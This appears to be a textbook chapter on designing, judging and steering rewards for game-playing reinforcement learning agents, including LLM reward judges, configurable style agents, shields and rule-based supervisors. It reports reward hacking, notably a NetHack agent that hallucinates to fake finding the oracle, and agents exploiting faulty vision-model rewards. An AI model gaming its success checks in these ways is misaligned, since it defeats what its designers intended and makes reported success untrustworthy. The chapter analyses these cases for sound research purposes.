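To check the judge, Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents without knowing which was which. At least two people judged each pair.

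| Source of the judgement | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video and game data | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with game data only | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video only | 63.0% |

The full judge did nearly as well as people, who had only the video. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Most of the judge's accuracy came from the numerical data, and adding video raised agreement by less than three points. A designer who can't get speeds, positions and collisions out of a game should therefore expect a much worse judge.

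The filter probably contributed very little. It needed about 100 comparisons before it could predict clearly better than chance which of two rewards would produce the preferred agent. Each run collected ten comparisons per round, so the filter had none in the first round and 30 by the fourth. The system was therefore discarding five of its ten rewards more or less at random, and its advantage over the one-reward version, if real, came from training several agents and choosing between them. Saving comparisons from earlier runs could make the filter useful from the start.

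Even then, the filter would predict GPT-4.1's preferences, not people's. If the judge misses a fault, it will pick agents that have it, and the filter will learn to keep rewards that permit it. This may partly explain why the runs without human comments went wrong.

The rewards varied little. All 200 that Ma and colleagues analysed included terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91 per cent penalised jerky driving. More than half rewarded staying near the centre line in terms whose names suggested an optimal path, although the fastest route through a corner usually runs from one edge of the track to the other. By adjusting only the weights, the researchers could make nearly all the rewards correlate almost perfectly with the best one.

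Poor weights therefore seemed to explain much of the difference between good and bad runs. To test this, Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights in two of the weaker runs to match the best reward as closely as possible, then retrained the agents. Performance improved in one run, while in the other the agent finished in better positions but collided more.

### Correcting the weights round by round

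Language models may be more useful for adjusting the weights of reward terms than for inventing the terms. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) tested weight adjustment at the game company Electronic Arts. A PPO agent had to lap a track as fast as possible without leaving it. Its reward had four fixed terms: speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following the track. OpenAI's o3 chose only their weights.

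After each round of training, o3 received the weights it had tried so far and a summary of the results, including the success rate, the share of episodes that ended off the road and the average speed. It then proposed new weights. A human expert did the same job with the same written summaries, and neither could see the agent drive. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed a lap, over 50 episodes with each of five random seeds.

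| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from o3 | 12.4 | 73.6 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 80.4 |
| Weights from the expert | 0.0 | 13.6 | 66.0 | 86.8 | 93.6 | 26.0 |

The language model found reasonable weights sooner, but the expert found better ones. A designer would keep the best agent rather than the last, so the fair comparison is 80 per cent for the language model's best agent against 94 per cent for the expert's. Successful laps took almost the same time, at 855 and 850 steps.

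In the last round, the expert set the off-road penalty too high. The logged weights show that it rose from 50 to 100 while the other weights stayed the same. Timeouts went from zero to 52 per cent of episodes, apparently because many agents no longer drove fast enough to finish. But the standard deviation between seeds was 43 percentage points, so some agents trained with the larger penalty must have done far better than others. The paper's confidence interval of about six points was calculated as if all 250 episodes were independent, which makes the drop in performance look more certain than it is.

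Afonso and colleagues tested one task, with one sequence of weights from o3 and one from the expert. They did not try random search, which might also find good values for four weights in six attempts. The prompt also included a fair amount of expertise, covering what each term does, when to raise or lower it and which values might cause trouble. Their results suggest o3 can save an expert some rounds of adjustment, but a person still has to design the terms and choose which statistics to report.

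The language model cannot detect a fault that those statistics don't measure. Afonso and colleagues also tried giving a vision-language model single images of the agent's driving, but this was not reliable enough to use.

### Motif: a reward from game messages

NetHack describes many events in short messages such as "The door opens," so a language model can judge play without seeing the screen. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) built a reward from these messages. They showed Meta's language model Llama 2 70B pairs of messages from an earlier agent's games and asked it to choose the better one or neither. They then used its choices to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry rule. They no longer needed Llama 2 after that, which kept training fast.

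If $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score for a message, the agent received

$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_\phi}{N^{\beta}} & \text{if } r_\phi \ge \epsilon \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $N$ counts how often the message has appeared in the episode. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes low scores, which are more likely to be noise. Dividing by $N^\beta$ keeps the agent from triggering the same message over and over. With $\beta = 1$, for example, a message worth 2 points pays 2 the first time, 1 the second and 0.67 the third.

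An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. The score encourages an agent to hurry down into the dungeon, where it meets monsters it is too weak to fight. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained more experience, lived longer and was less likely to kill its pet.

Llama 2 often ranked messages higher if they come just before progress, such as one about a door opening, so the agent could learn what was useful before reaching a distant success. The reward resembles a good potential function in this way, but it can change which policy is best.

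### Hallucinating the goal

In one task, the agent earns 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. An agent trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, while no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. However, Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level.

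The agent had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. It then stayed near another monster without attacking it until that monster looked like the oracle. The success check is based on appearance, so it counted the task as complete.

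An agent trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to bad behaviour when combined. A simpler reading is that the oracle reward was always faulty, but agents were too weak to exploit it until they learned to survive by training with Motif. Either way, a designer who adds a helpful reward to an old one should recheck the old one. The level the agent reached would have been a good hidden measure of its behaviour.

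When the researchers stopped counting success during hallucinations, Motif still performed well, though with a lower success rate. When they reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without really changing its meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the oracle as intended. The same rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary score task. A designer could not have predicted the change in behavior by reading the two prompts, so each change of wording calls for a new test of the trained agent.

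Deliberate changes to the prompt worked more predictably. Asking Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise their gold produced an agent that collected 106 per cent more gold than one trained with a neutral prompt. A preference for combat raised kills by 150 per cent, while a preference for going deeper raised descents by only 17 per cent. Each behaviour required a new reward model and a newly trained agent.

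### Judging from images

Most games don't describe events in text, so the judge has to work from the screen. A common method is to have a model such as CLIP measure how similar an agent's recent play is to a written instruction, and to use that similarity as the reward. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that agents with this reward often did worse in Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter and a MiniGrid task than agents with only a curiosity bonus.

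The main cause was false positives, or rewards for play that did not follow the instruction. The models gave high scores even when the researchers played a clip backwards or put "do not" in front of the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned to move in the rewarded direction instead of making the carefully timed moves the instruction called for. False negatives, where good play goes unrewarded, did less harm because they deprive the agent of a hint, whereas false positives give it a reason to repeat bad play. Huang and colleagues improved learning by replacing the graded similarity with a yes/no reward, which produces fewer false positives.

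Newer models can answer direct questions about a scene, though not always reliably. In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) showed several of them 5,500 frames from the racing game Trackmania and asked whether the car was in the middle of the road, moving forward or hitting a barrier. One person labelled the same frames in less than an hour. The models' answers about barrier hits were graded by F1 score, which falls when a model misses hits or reports false ones. The best model, ChatGPT-5.4, scored 70 out of 100, and Qwen3.5 scored 39. Nemotron3-Omni scored 0.4 because it almost never reported a hit, although 89 per cent of its answers were correct because hits are rare.

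Schmid and Frosio used a small amount of human labelling to fit a formula that corrects a model's answers by combining its responses to all three questions. Combining them helps because the answers are related. For example, a car in the middle of the road is unlikely to be touching a barrier. The correction raised the barrier score to 76 for ChatGPT-5.4 and 67 for Nemotron3-Omni. In Wreckfest, a visually more complex demolition-derby game, the best score was only 22 even after the correction.

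In a second paper, *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026), they trained a Trackmania agent on recorded human play that Qwen3.5 had labelled. The agent spent 43 per cent of its time in the middle of the road when asked to stay there and 37 per cent when asked to avoid it. An agent that simply imitated the recordings spent 45 per cent of its time in the middle and hit the barriers less often than the steered agent under either request. The labels had some effect on the agent's driving, but not enough to be very useful yet.

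A vision-language model can also compare images instead of scoring them one at a time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such a model's preferences in *VLM-AR3L* to train one reward model that scores single images and another that detects progress between consecutive ones. They report that the combination consistently outperforms earlier rewards learned from vision-language models.

### Computing cost and human time

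Automating reward design shifts much of the work from people to computers. A full Sophy training run takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. If training time scales with length, the 20 shorter runs in Ma and colleagues' four rounds would take 40 days on the same equipment, or less if several sets of equipment ran in parallel. Training the final agent takes another ten days. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with earlier methods for generating rewards, which often need either human feedback or an extensive search. It proposes splitting a task into short stages so that each needs only a simple reward.

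A studio that can afford the computing saves the most by automating the writing and revising of the reward, and much less by replacing the human judge. Each round in Gran Turismo produced five agents, and GPT-4.1 saw at most three minutes of each, so a person could watch the same footage in 15 minutes. This would add little to the days of training in each round, and the designer might notice faults that the model misses. Five agents per round are few enough for a person to judge, although Ma and colleagues are right that human judging becomes impractical as the number of rewards grows, as in a search over hundreds of them.

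Automatic judging makes more sense for a method like Motif, where the reward model needs very many comparisons. Even there, a few hundred human answers would be enough to check whether the model's preferences match the designer's. Terms of service and content filters can also limit the choice of judge. Schmid and Frosio note that ChatGPT's terms forbid using its output to train other AI systems, and that some models' filters block the crashes and violence common in games.

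## Training one agent whose behaviour can be adjusted afterwards

Training usually produces an agent with one fixed balance between the task and the designer's other wishes, whether a person or a language model writes the reward. That balance is hard to choose in advance, and changing it means training again. *Stack more levels* (2026), for example, trains separate Mario agents to run, kill enemies and collect coins, each with its own style bonus. Designers can instead train a single agent on many balances and let the user pick one while it plays.

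### Giving the agent its own weights

The reward has a fixed task part and an adjustable style part:

$$r(s,a;\theta) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i\, r_{\text{style},i}(s,a)$$

A style is a way of doing a task, such as driving cautiously. Each $r_{\text{style},i}$ rewards one style, and its weight $\theta_i$ sets how much that style counts. The weights change from one training episode to the next, so the agent receives them as inputs alongside the game state. Otherwise, the same move in the same situation would earn different rewards for no reason the agent could detect. Treating the weights as part of the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP again.

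In the earlier racing example, aggressive driving was best for collision weights below 1 and careful driving for weights between 1 and 7. An ordinary agent learns only the style that is best for the weight its designer chose. An agent that receives the weight as an input can learn both styles, and the user can choose between them after training.

Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022), in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, tested this at Ubisoft in a small turn-based shooter where three heroes fight five enemies. Their agent, CARI, received seven reward weights, drawn at random for every episode. Training it took 15 hours, while training seven separate agents with fixed weights for comparison took 105 hours in total. The table shows averages over 500 games for five of the styles.

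| Requested style | Wins, separate agent | Wins, CARI | Style measure, separate agent | Style measure, CARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact (stabbings per game) | 53% | 45% | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Sniper (shots per game) | 77% | 67% | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Grouped (distance between heroes) | 44% | 72% | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Scattered (distance between heroes) | 26% | 41% | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Safe (health lost) | 61% | 88% | 63% | 50% |

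The separate Grouped agent received a reward at the end of every turn for keeping its heroes together, and 38 per cent of its games ran out of time. CARI had also trained in episodes with a much larger reward for winning, and only 14 per cent of its Grouped games ran out of time. But it also kept its heroes further apart, so some of its extra wins may come from following the style less closely. The Safe result is more convincing because CARI improved on both measures.

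### Which weights to practise

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues at Sony (2026) applied the idea to much larger games in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*. They trained agents for Gran Turismo 7 and for Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game whose heroine, Aloy, fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six other weapons, some with ammunition that can burn, freeze or stun a machine. The researchers wrote 18 style rewards: one for melee combat, one for traps, six for particular weapons, seven for elemental effects and three for removing parts of a machine.

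Many of these styles are incompatible, since Aloy cannot do most of her damage with both the spear and traps. In 87 per cent of training episodes, the software therefore picked one style, drew its weight from a continuous range and set the rest to zero. It drew all 18 weights independently in 10 per cent of episodes and set them all to zero in the remaining 3 per cent. Drawing the weights independently every time made the agent significantly worse. The agent was also significantly worse when the chosen style always had the exact weight used in the tests. This second result surprised the researchers, and apparently training on a range of weights helps the agent perform better at each one.

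Relabelling stored experience gives the agent still more practice. The training algorithm, a relative of SAC, reuses stored moves, as DQN does. Style weights affect the reward but not what happens in the game, so the software can calculate what an old move would have earned under a different request. For example, a spear blow might earn 3 points of task reward and 10 of melee reward. With a melee weight of 0.5, it is worth 8 points. Under a request for traps instead, it would be worth 3, so the agent can learn about both requests from one blow.

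In Horizon, each stored move kept its original weights and was also relabelled with four freshly drawn sets. Without relabelling, the agent won considerably less often against the two hardest enemies and followed the style considerably less closely. Relabelling with one extra set was better than none, but the agent won fewer fights than with four. More sets also slow each training step.

Designers still have to choose the range for each weight. The maximum weight was 0.3 for the Skykiller, an explosive weapon that the agent favours anyway, and 30 for the Icestorm Boltblaster, which it otherwise rarely uses. A range doesn't have to be as precise as a single number, but designers need to know the game well enough to set it.

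### Horizon Forbidden West

The tests covered 20 styles: the 18 above, a default with every weight at zero, and a "No Skykiller" style with a negative weight. Five training runs each produced one agent. In each style, each agent fought 19 kinds of machine ten times in each of three places, making 57,000 battles in total. The researchers set the requested weight to about 95 per cent of its limit. The style score is the share of damage done in the requested way or, for the last row, the share of the relevant parts removed.

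| Request | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | – | 1.00 |
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| One of six weapons | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Acid, adhesive, fire or frost | 0.84–0.85 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Purgewater | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Plasma | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Removing canisters, shields or weapons | 0.37–0.60 | 0.94–0.97 |

The agent follows weapon requests almost perfectly, and it won 97 per cent of its fights when asked to avoid the Skykiller, its favourite weapon. The low score for shock looks worse than it is, because only damage done while the machine is stunned counts, and Aloy usually has to do some damage first to stun it. The averages include many easy opponents, and the agent won only about 60 per cent of its fights against the toughest machine, the Slaughterspine.

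A request specifies only part of how the agent plays. The five agents had trained in the same way, but when asked for an elemental effect, they chose different combinations of weapons. A designer who wants a particular combination has to request it too.

Requests never changed during a training episode, but the agent could handle a change mid-fight. For every pair of the six weapon styles, the researchers switched the request from one style to the other when the enemy's health fell below half. The agent selected the new weapon after 3.5 steps on average, or 0.7 seconds, and its win rate and style score stayed close to 1.

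The agent also did well against three machines it had never fought, winning 88 to 95 per cent of the fights with style scores of 0.71 to 0.77. One of the three, the Dreadwing, flies, and none of the machines it trained against do. Pairs of enemies were much harder because the agent had only trained against one at a time.

| Enemy | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One Thunderjaw | 0.77 | 0.75 |
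| Two Thunderjaws | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| One Specter Prime | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Two Specter Primes | 0.74 | 0.33 |

Capobianco and colleagues call this competitive, and two such machines would be harder for anyone to fight. But the agent lost most of these fights while largely keeping to its style, so a good style score on a new level does not mean the agent can still do its task.

The agent handled two requests at once better than its training would suggest, since it had hardly ever been trained on pairs of strong requests. The researchers tried 16 sensible combinations of a weapon or trap with an elemental effect. The requested weapon or trap did the most damage in 15 of them, and the requested effect ranked first in 12. If two requests conflict, the agent favours the one that earns it more reward.

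### The price of a strong request

As the melee weight rises, the agent fights more with its spear and its win rate falls from nearly 1.0 to 0.4. This is hard to reconcile with the win rate of 0.83 in the main test, where the weight was already at 95 per cent of its maximum. Perhaps the win rate falls steeply at the very top of the range, or the two tests used different enemies. Either way, the user can plot win rate against fighting style for the one trained agent and pick a point, whereas fixed weights would require a new training run for each point.

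An adjustable agent might perform each style worse than an agent trained only on that style. To test this, the researchers trained specialists in five styles where the adjustable agent had a low win rate or a low style score.

| Style | Style score, adjustable | Style score, specialist | Win rate, adjustable | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
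| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

In the first three styles, the specialists were slightly better. The shock specialist followed its style more closely but lost far more often, so the better choice depends on what the designer values. The canister specialist did worse on both measures. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles helps the agent explore and understand the game, which would explain this result. One Horizon training run took about three days on a high-end graphics processor. Training 18 specialists for equally long would take 54 days on the same equipment, which is a lot of computing time for about three points of win rate.

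### Removing parts with explosives

Machines in Horizon carry shields, weapons and canisters that a player can shoot off. When asked to remove parts, the agent removed more than twice as many as it did under other requests. The reward counted a part as removed whether it came off or was destroyed, so the agent learned to fire the Skykiller's explosives, which often take out several parts at once. The researchers call this a crude strategy.

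Lowering the weight would not fix this. Parts would have less influence on the agent's behaviour, but the reward would still not favour a clean shot over an explosion. The designer would have to reward only detached parts and retrain the agent.

The part rewards may also have caused some fights against the three weakest machines to last until a 20-minute limit, including 57 of 1,140 recorded fights against the Burrower, which has only 95 points of health. The researchers think that parts were worth so much more than killing such a weak machine that the agent kept chasing it, looking for the perfect shot. This resembles the agent that delays reaching its goal to collect a bonus for looking at a marker.

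### Fuel, tyres and distance in Gran Turismo

A racing driver may want to save fuel or tyres to put off a pit stop. With the strongest saving requests, Sony's agent could go up to 60 per cent longer between stops, but each lap took 2 to 3 seconds longer. The researchers tested fuel saving and tyre saving separately, using one car on one track, with faster fuel use or tyre wear than normal.

Whether saving fuel is worthwhile depends on the race. If a tank lasts 10 laps and the race is 12 laps long, a car at full pace needs one stop. Saving as much fuel as possible would avoid the stop but lose 24 to 36 seconds. The car only needs to stretch its tank by 20 per cent, so a weaker request to save fuel should be enough and lose less time. An adjustable weight is useful here because the right value depends on how the race develops.

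Negative weights can produce distinct behaviour. When the agent earned a reward instead of a penalty for wearing out its tyres, it learned to drift through corners.

The user adjusts aggressiveness by setting how much room the agent should leave in front, behind and to the side, and the agent receives a penalty for coming closer. In five-car races, agents with smaller side margins gained more places from behind and defended a lead better, but also collided more.

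### Asking for a result instead of a weight

A weight sets how much something matters to the agent, but the user has to find out what behaviour results. CARI lets the designer change the weights after training, but this problem remains. *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (2022), by CARI's creators, acknowledges the problem and introduces CARMI, an agent that takes target statistics instead of weights. These statistics, such as the number of shots per turn, are measured relative to human players on the same level. A target of −1.96 for shots means shooting as little as the 2.5 per cent of players who shoot least.

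If $d_t$ is the distance between the agent's statistics and its target after step $t$, the agent receives a reward of $d_{t-1} - d_t$ on each step and a penalty of $d_T$ at the end. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving a total of $d_0 - 2d_T$. Since $d_0$ is the same whatever the agent does, and the reward has no term for winning, the best policy finishes as close to the target as possible.

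The targets came from 25 people who played seven training levels. These people won 88 per cent of their games on the training levels and 95 per cent on two new levels, while CARMI's win rate rose from 68 to 74 per cent. CARMI also correctly predicted that one group of players would find the new levels harder, although the margin of error for that group was 25 percentage points. CARMI's mix of styles was clearly closer to the players' than CARI's was on the training levels, but this advantage mostly disappeared on the new levels, where there were only 50 human games to compare with.

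*UBCL* (Cilan and Özgövde, 2025) trains agents without human data. The agents play a two-against-two game and practise meeting targets drawn evenly from the whole range of six behaviour measures, including combinations that no person would show. A real player's statistics from one game could then set the target, so an agent could replace someone who loses their connection. The agents matched scoring targets most closely and were less accurate on cooperation and mobility.

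Targets are easier to understand than weights, but Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues warn that in a long game, an agent can reach the right totals in ways no player would. They suggest using more statistics, which narrows the agent's options but doesn't guarantee that it plays like a person.

### Styles without a reward

Weights and targets can adjust only what somebody has already defined. None of Horizon's 18 weights represents removing parts cleanly, so a user cannot request it by changing them. A user also cannot request a graceful fighter or a driver who is fun to race against unless a designer first finds a way to measure grace or fun.

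When people can show a style but not define it, an agent can learn the style reward from demonstrations. In *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), Ahlberg, Sestini and colleagues at Electronic Arts train one network per style to judge whether a move came from the demonstrations or from the agent. The agent gets more reward when the network judges its moves to be from the demonstrations. The user's inputs scale these learned rewards, so setting one style to 0 and another to 1 rewards only the second. This method still needs recordings of every style, and the result can be no better than the recordings.

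Even when a style has a good reward, an agent may not respond reliably to weights outside its training range. CARI responded sensibly to some such weights, but Capobianco and colleagues consider their agents reliable only within the range used in training, and advise testing across the whole range a user can select. An agent trained without style inputs can't be adjusted this way, so a designer who wants to change its behaviour without retraining has to intervene in its choice of actions.

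## Steering a trained or training agent by changing its action choices

A designer can put a separate component between the agent and the game to overrule the agent's choices without changing the reward. The strictest kind, a shield, enforces a rule on every step, whereas a constraint limits only an average. Gentler versions only lower an action's score or make it less likely. Shields and these gentler versions are all forms of policy shaping, which means changing the scores or probabilities of actions directly.

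### Building a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a rule and a simplified model of the game.

They write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "at every step from now on" and $X$ means "at the next step". In one of their test games, a robot on a grid must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. If $b$ stands for "the robot is on a bomb", the rule is

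$$G\,\neg\,(b \wedge Xb \wedge XXb)$$

In words, the robot is never on a bomb now, at the next step and at the step after that.

The model lists the situations that matter for the rule and which of them can follow each action. It needs no probabilities and can leave out the rest of the game. Software then treats the problem as a contest in which the agent chooses an action and an opponent chooses the worst outcome the model allows. It marks every situation that breaks the rule, then repeatedly marks any situation where every available action could lead to a marked one, until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked situation.

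Working backwards lets the shield block an action long before it would cause a failure. Suppose a submarine can rise or dive one level per step, uses one unit of oxygen per step, and must not run out before it surfaces. At depth 20 with 21 units left, it can safely stay where it is for one step. Diving would leave it at depth 21 with 20 units, one too few to reach the surface. The shield therefore blocks the dive, even though the oxygen would last another 20 steps.

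A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions. This amounts to a new MDP with the unsafe actions removed, so algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge, provided the agent can observe whatever the shield tracks, such as the number of steps spent on a bomb. A shield that acts after the choice replaces the action if it is unsafe, which also works with an already trained agent that has no information about the shield.

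If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide how to reward it when the shield replaces its action. The designer can penalize the agent for its original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, the agent has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions. The penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stop either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

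Shielding did not hurt performance in any of the four settings that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, and it often sped up learning. A DQN agent learning to drive around a block was still hitting walls at the end of training. With a shield, it never hit one and learned faster. They also tested shielding on the Atari game Seaquest, in which the preference-trained agent described earlier never learned to surface for air. Their shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The agent obeyed both rules and scored about as well as it did without the shield.

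### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, however badly it has learned, and that the shield blocks an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation that the agent could no longer prevent. Both proofs assume that the model covers everything that can happen in the game. If the game has a current that can push the submarine down a level and the model omits it, the submarine can still run out of oxygen.

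The shield also needs correct information. In Seaquest, it read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the emulator's memory, while the agent received only the screen image. A studio can usually read such values directly from its own game, but a shield that had to work them out from the screen could make mistakes.

The method can enforce only rules of the form "something bad never happens". A shield could stop the CoastRunners boat from driving the wrong way, but it couldn't enforce "the boat eventually finishes", because a boat that hasn't finished yet could still finish later. Adding a deadline would make the rule enforceable, but the designer would then need a model detailed enough to show how to finish in time, and finding that out is most of what the agent was supposed to learn.

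### Shields in Pac-Man

In Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. A strict shield works poorly in this game because two ghosts can trap the player in a corridor. If the model allows the ghosts to move anywhere, there may be no action that is certain to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore uses a shield that blocks actions according to their risk, which is calculated with Storm, a program that computes probabilities in an MDP. This shield gives no absolute guarantee of safety, and the calculated risk is only as accurate as the model of how the ghosts move.

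*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses a shield that needs much less knowledge of the game. Twelve sensors detect whether a ghost is one or two cells away. In the shield's model, the agent makes its chosen move and then stands still for a step, while each ghost may move to any neighbouring cell on both steps. The more likely a ghost is to end up in the agent's cell, the less safe the action is rated.

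A designer can check such a short rule by reading it, but the rule can be wrong. It may count a move as dangerous when the agent could keep running, and it does not count a three-cell dead end as dangerous when a ghost is some way behind. Other researchers try to avoid writing the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, learns it. A learned model is most likely to be wrong in situations the agent has rarely met, so the shield gives the least protection there.

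### Supervisors that apply written rules

Designers may want rules that have exceptions or that can conflict. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses a logic designed for obligations, permissions and exceptions. Its "normative supervisor" checks every available action against the rules during play and passes the permitted ones to the agent, which picks the one with the highest Q-value.

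The main test was "vegan" Pac-Man. In the ordinary game, a power pellet makes the ghosts scared for a while, and Pac-Man earns 200 points for eating one. The vegan rule forbids eating ghosts. The supervisor has to translate this rule into moves, so the designers added linking rules. For example, if Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,5), going north to (2,4) puts Pac-Man next to the ghost, which might step into the same cell. The supervisor therefore counts this move as eating the ghost and forbids it.

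Two agents played 1,000 test games each. The "hungry" agent had learned to hunt scared ghosts. The "safe" agent had learned without being able to tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it avoided both.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, unsupervised | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Hungry, with the vegan rule | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Safe, unsupervised | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.07 |
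| Safe, with the vegan rule | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.02 |

The supervisor nearly eliminated ghost-eating without retraining, and the hungry agent won as often as before. Its score fell by 398 points, about 339 of which were points for the ghosts it no longer ate. The supervised hungry agent played about as well as the agent that had learned to avoid ghosts from the start.

The few remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two ghosts or in a corner. The supervisor checks one move at a time, so it can let Pac-Man walk into a trap that a shield with a good model would have predicted. When every move breaks a rule, the supervisor picks a "lesser evil" by counting the rules that each move satisfies and breaks. The count gives every rule the same weight, which is fine with one rule but would be a problem if a serious rule and a trivial one conflicted.

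The supervisor has other advantages over a shield. A designer can change the rules without recomputing anything, and the supervisor records which rule the agent broke in each violation. It can also handle rules that apply only after another rule has been broken, such as "do not ram other cars, but if you do, give the place back". Neufeld and colleagues argue that linear temporal logic cannot express such rules properly.

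The same supervisor can also work during training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), it evaluates the agent's actions instead of blocking them, and the agent learns to pursue both compliance and its original goal. This agent could in principle learn to avoid traps because it experiences the consequences of each move, but the supervisor would no longer block actions at each step. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) writes the vegan rule in another logic language and compares the results with the supervisor's. It also covers "vegetarian" Pac-Man, who may eat one of the two ghosts.

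### An artificial conscience

Eating a ghost is easy to define, but nobody can list every cruel or dishonest command a player might type into a text adventure. For the Jiminy Cricket games, Hendrycks and colleagues therefore used a language model, RoBERTa-large, trained on short everyday scenarios that people had labelled right or wrong. It gives each possible action a harm score $h(a)$. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the software subtracts a penalty $c$ from the action's Q-value:

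$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - c\,\mathbf{1}[h(a) > \tau]$$

Suppose the agent needs a lamp, and it values stealing one at 5.0 and asking for one at 4.2. A penalty of 1 lowers the value of stealing to 4.0, so the agent asks, but a penalty of 0.5 only lowers it to 4.5, so the agent still steals. If the classifier wrongly flags asking as well, both actions lose the same amount and the agent steals regardless of the size of the penalty.

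Hendrycks and colleagues set the penalty at 10, which in effect bans any flagged action as long as the agent has an unflagged alternative. The classifier's input is only the action, written as a sentence such as "I take the lamp", so it cannot identify whose lamp it is. On a hard test of moral judgements, its accuracy was only 63.4 per cent.

The conscience still worked fairly well, reducing average Immorality from 3.13 to 1.90 while completion barely fell, from 3.68 per cent to 3.64. The steered agent kept about 99 per cent of the unsteered agent's gain over random play. However, neither agent got very far, so the result is little evidence of how well the conscience would work in the later parts of these games, where following the expert walkthroughs causes far more harm.

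The paper's text reports a 64 per cent reduction in Immorality and improvement in 23 of the 25 games, but its table shows 39 per cent and 22 games. The larger percentage may come from dividing the difference by the lower score, 1.90, instead of the starting score, 3.13, which gives about 65 per cent. Just over half of the reduction comes from two games, Starcross and Moonmist. Without them, Immorality falls by about a quarter.

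### Compared with a penalty in the reward

As an alternative, Hendrycks and colleagues tried subtracting the penalty from the reward, using 0.5 for each immoral action. They also replaced the classifier with an oracle that read the games' true labels.

| Jiminy Cricket, average of 25 games | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
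| Penalty on the Q-value, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Penalty on the Q-value, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The two methods differ only modestly with the classifier. With the oracle, the conscience is far better because it rules out a harmful action the first time the agent considers it, whereas an agent with a penalty in its reward has to take the action to learn that it is penalized. The conscience agent also behaved better than the unsteered one at every stage of training, which matters if harm during training has real consequences.

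The comparison isn't quite even, because a penalty of 10 on the Q-value acts as a ban, while the agent may still take an action that has a penalty of 0.5 in the reward. A larger reward penalty might have closed some of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a reward penalty can be based on what an action led to, whereas the conscience has to be applied before the action is taken.

The threshold was important. When the researchers instead subtracted an amount proportional to the harm score, Immorality was 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08 per cent, because every small error in the score affected the agent's choices. They also tried a classifier trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is. It prevented less harm overall (Immorality 2.44), but harm from the most serious acts, such as killing, was lower than with the ordinary conscience (0.040 against 0.054).

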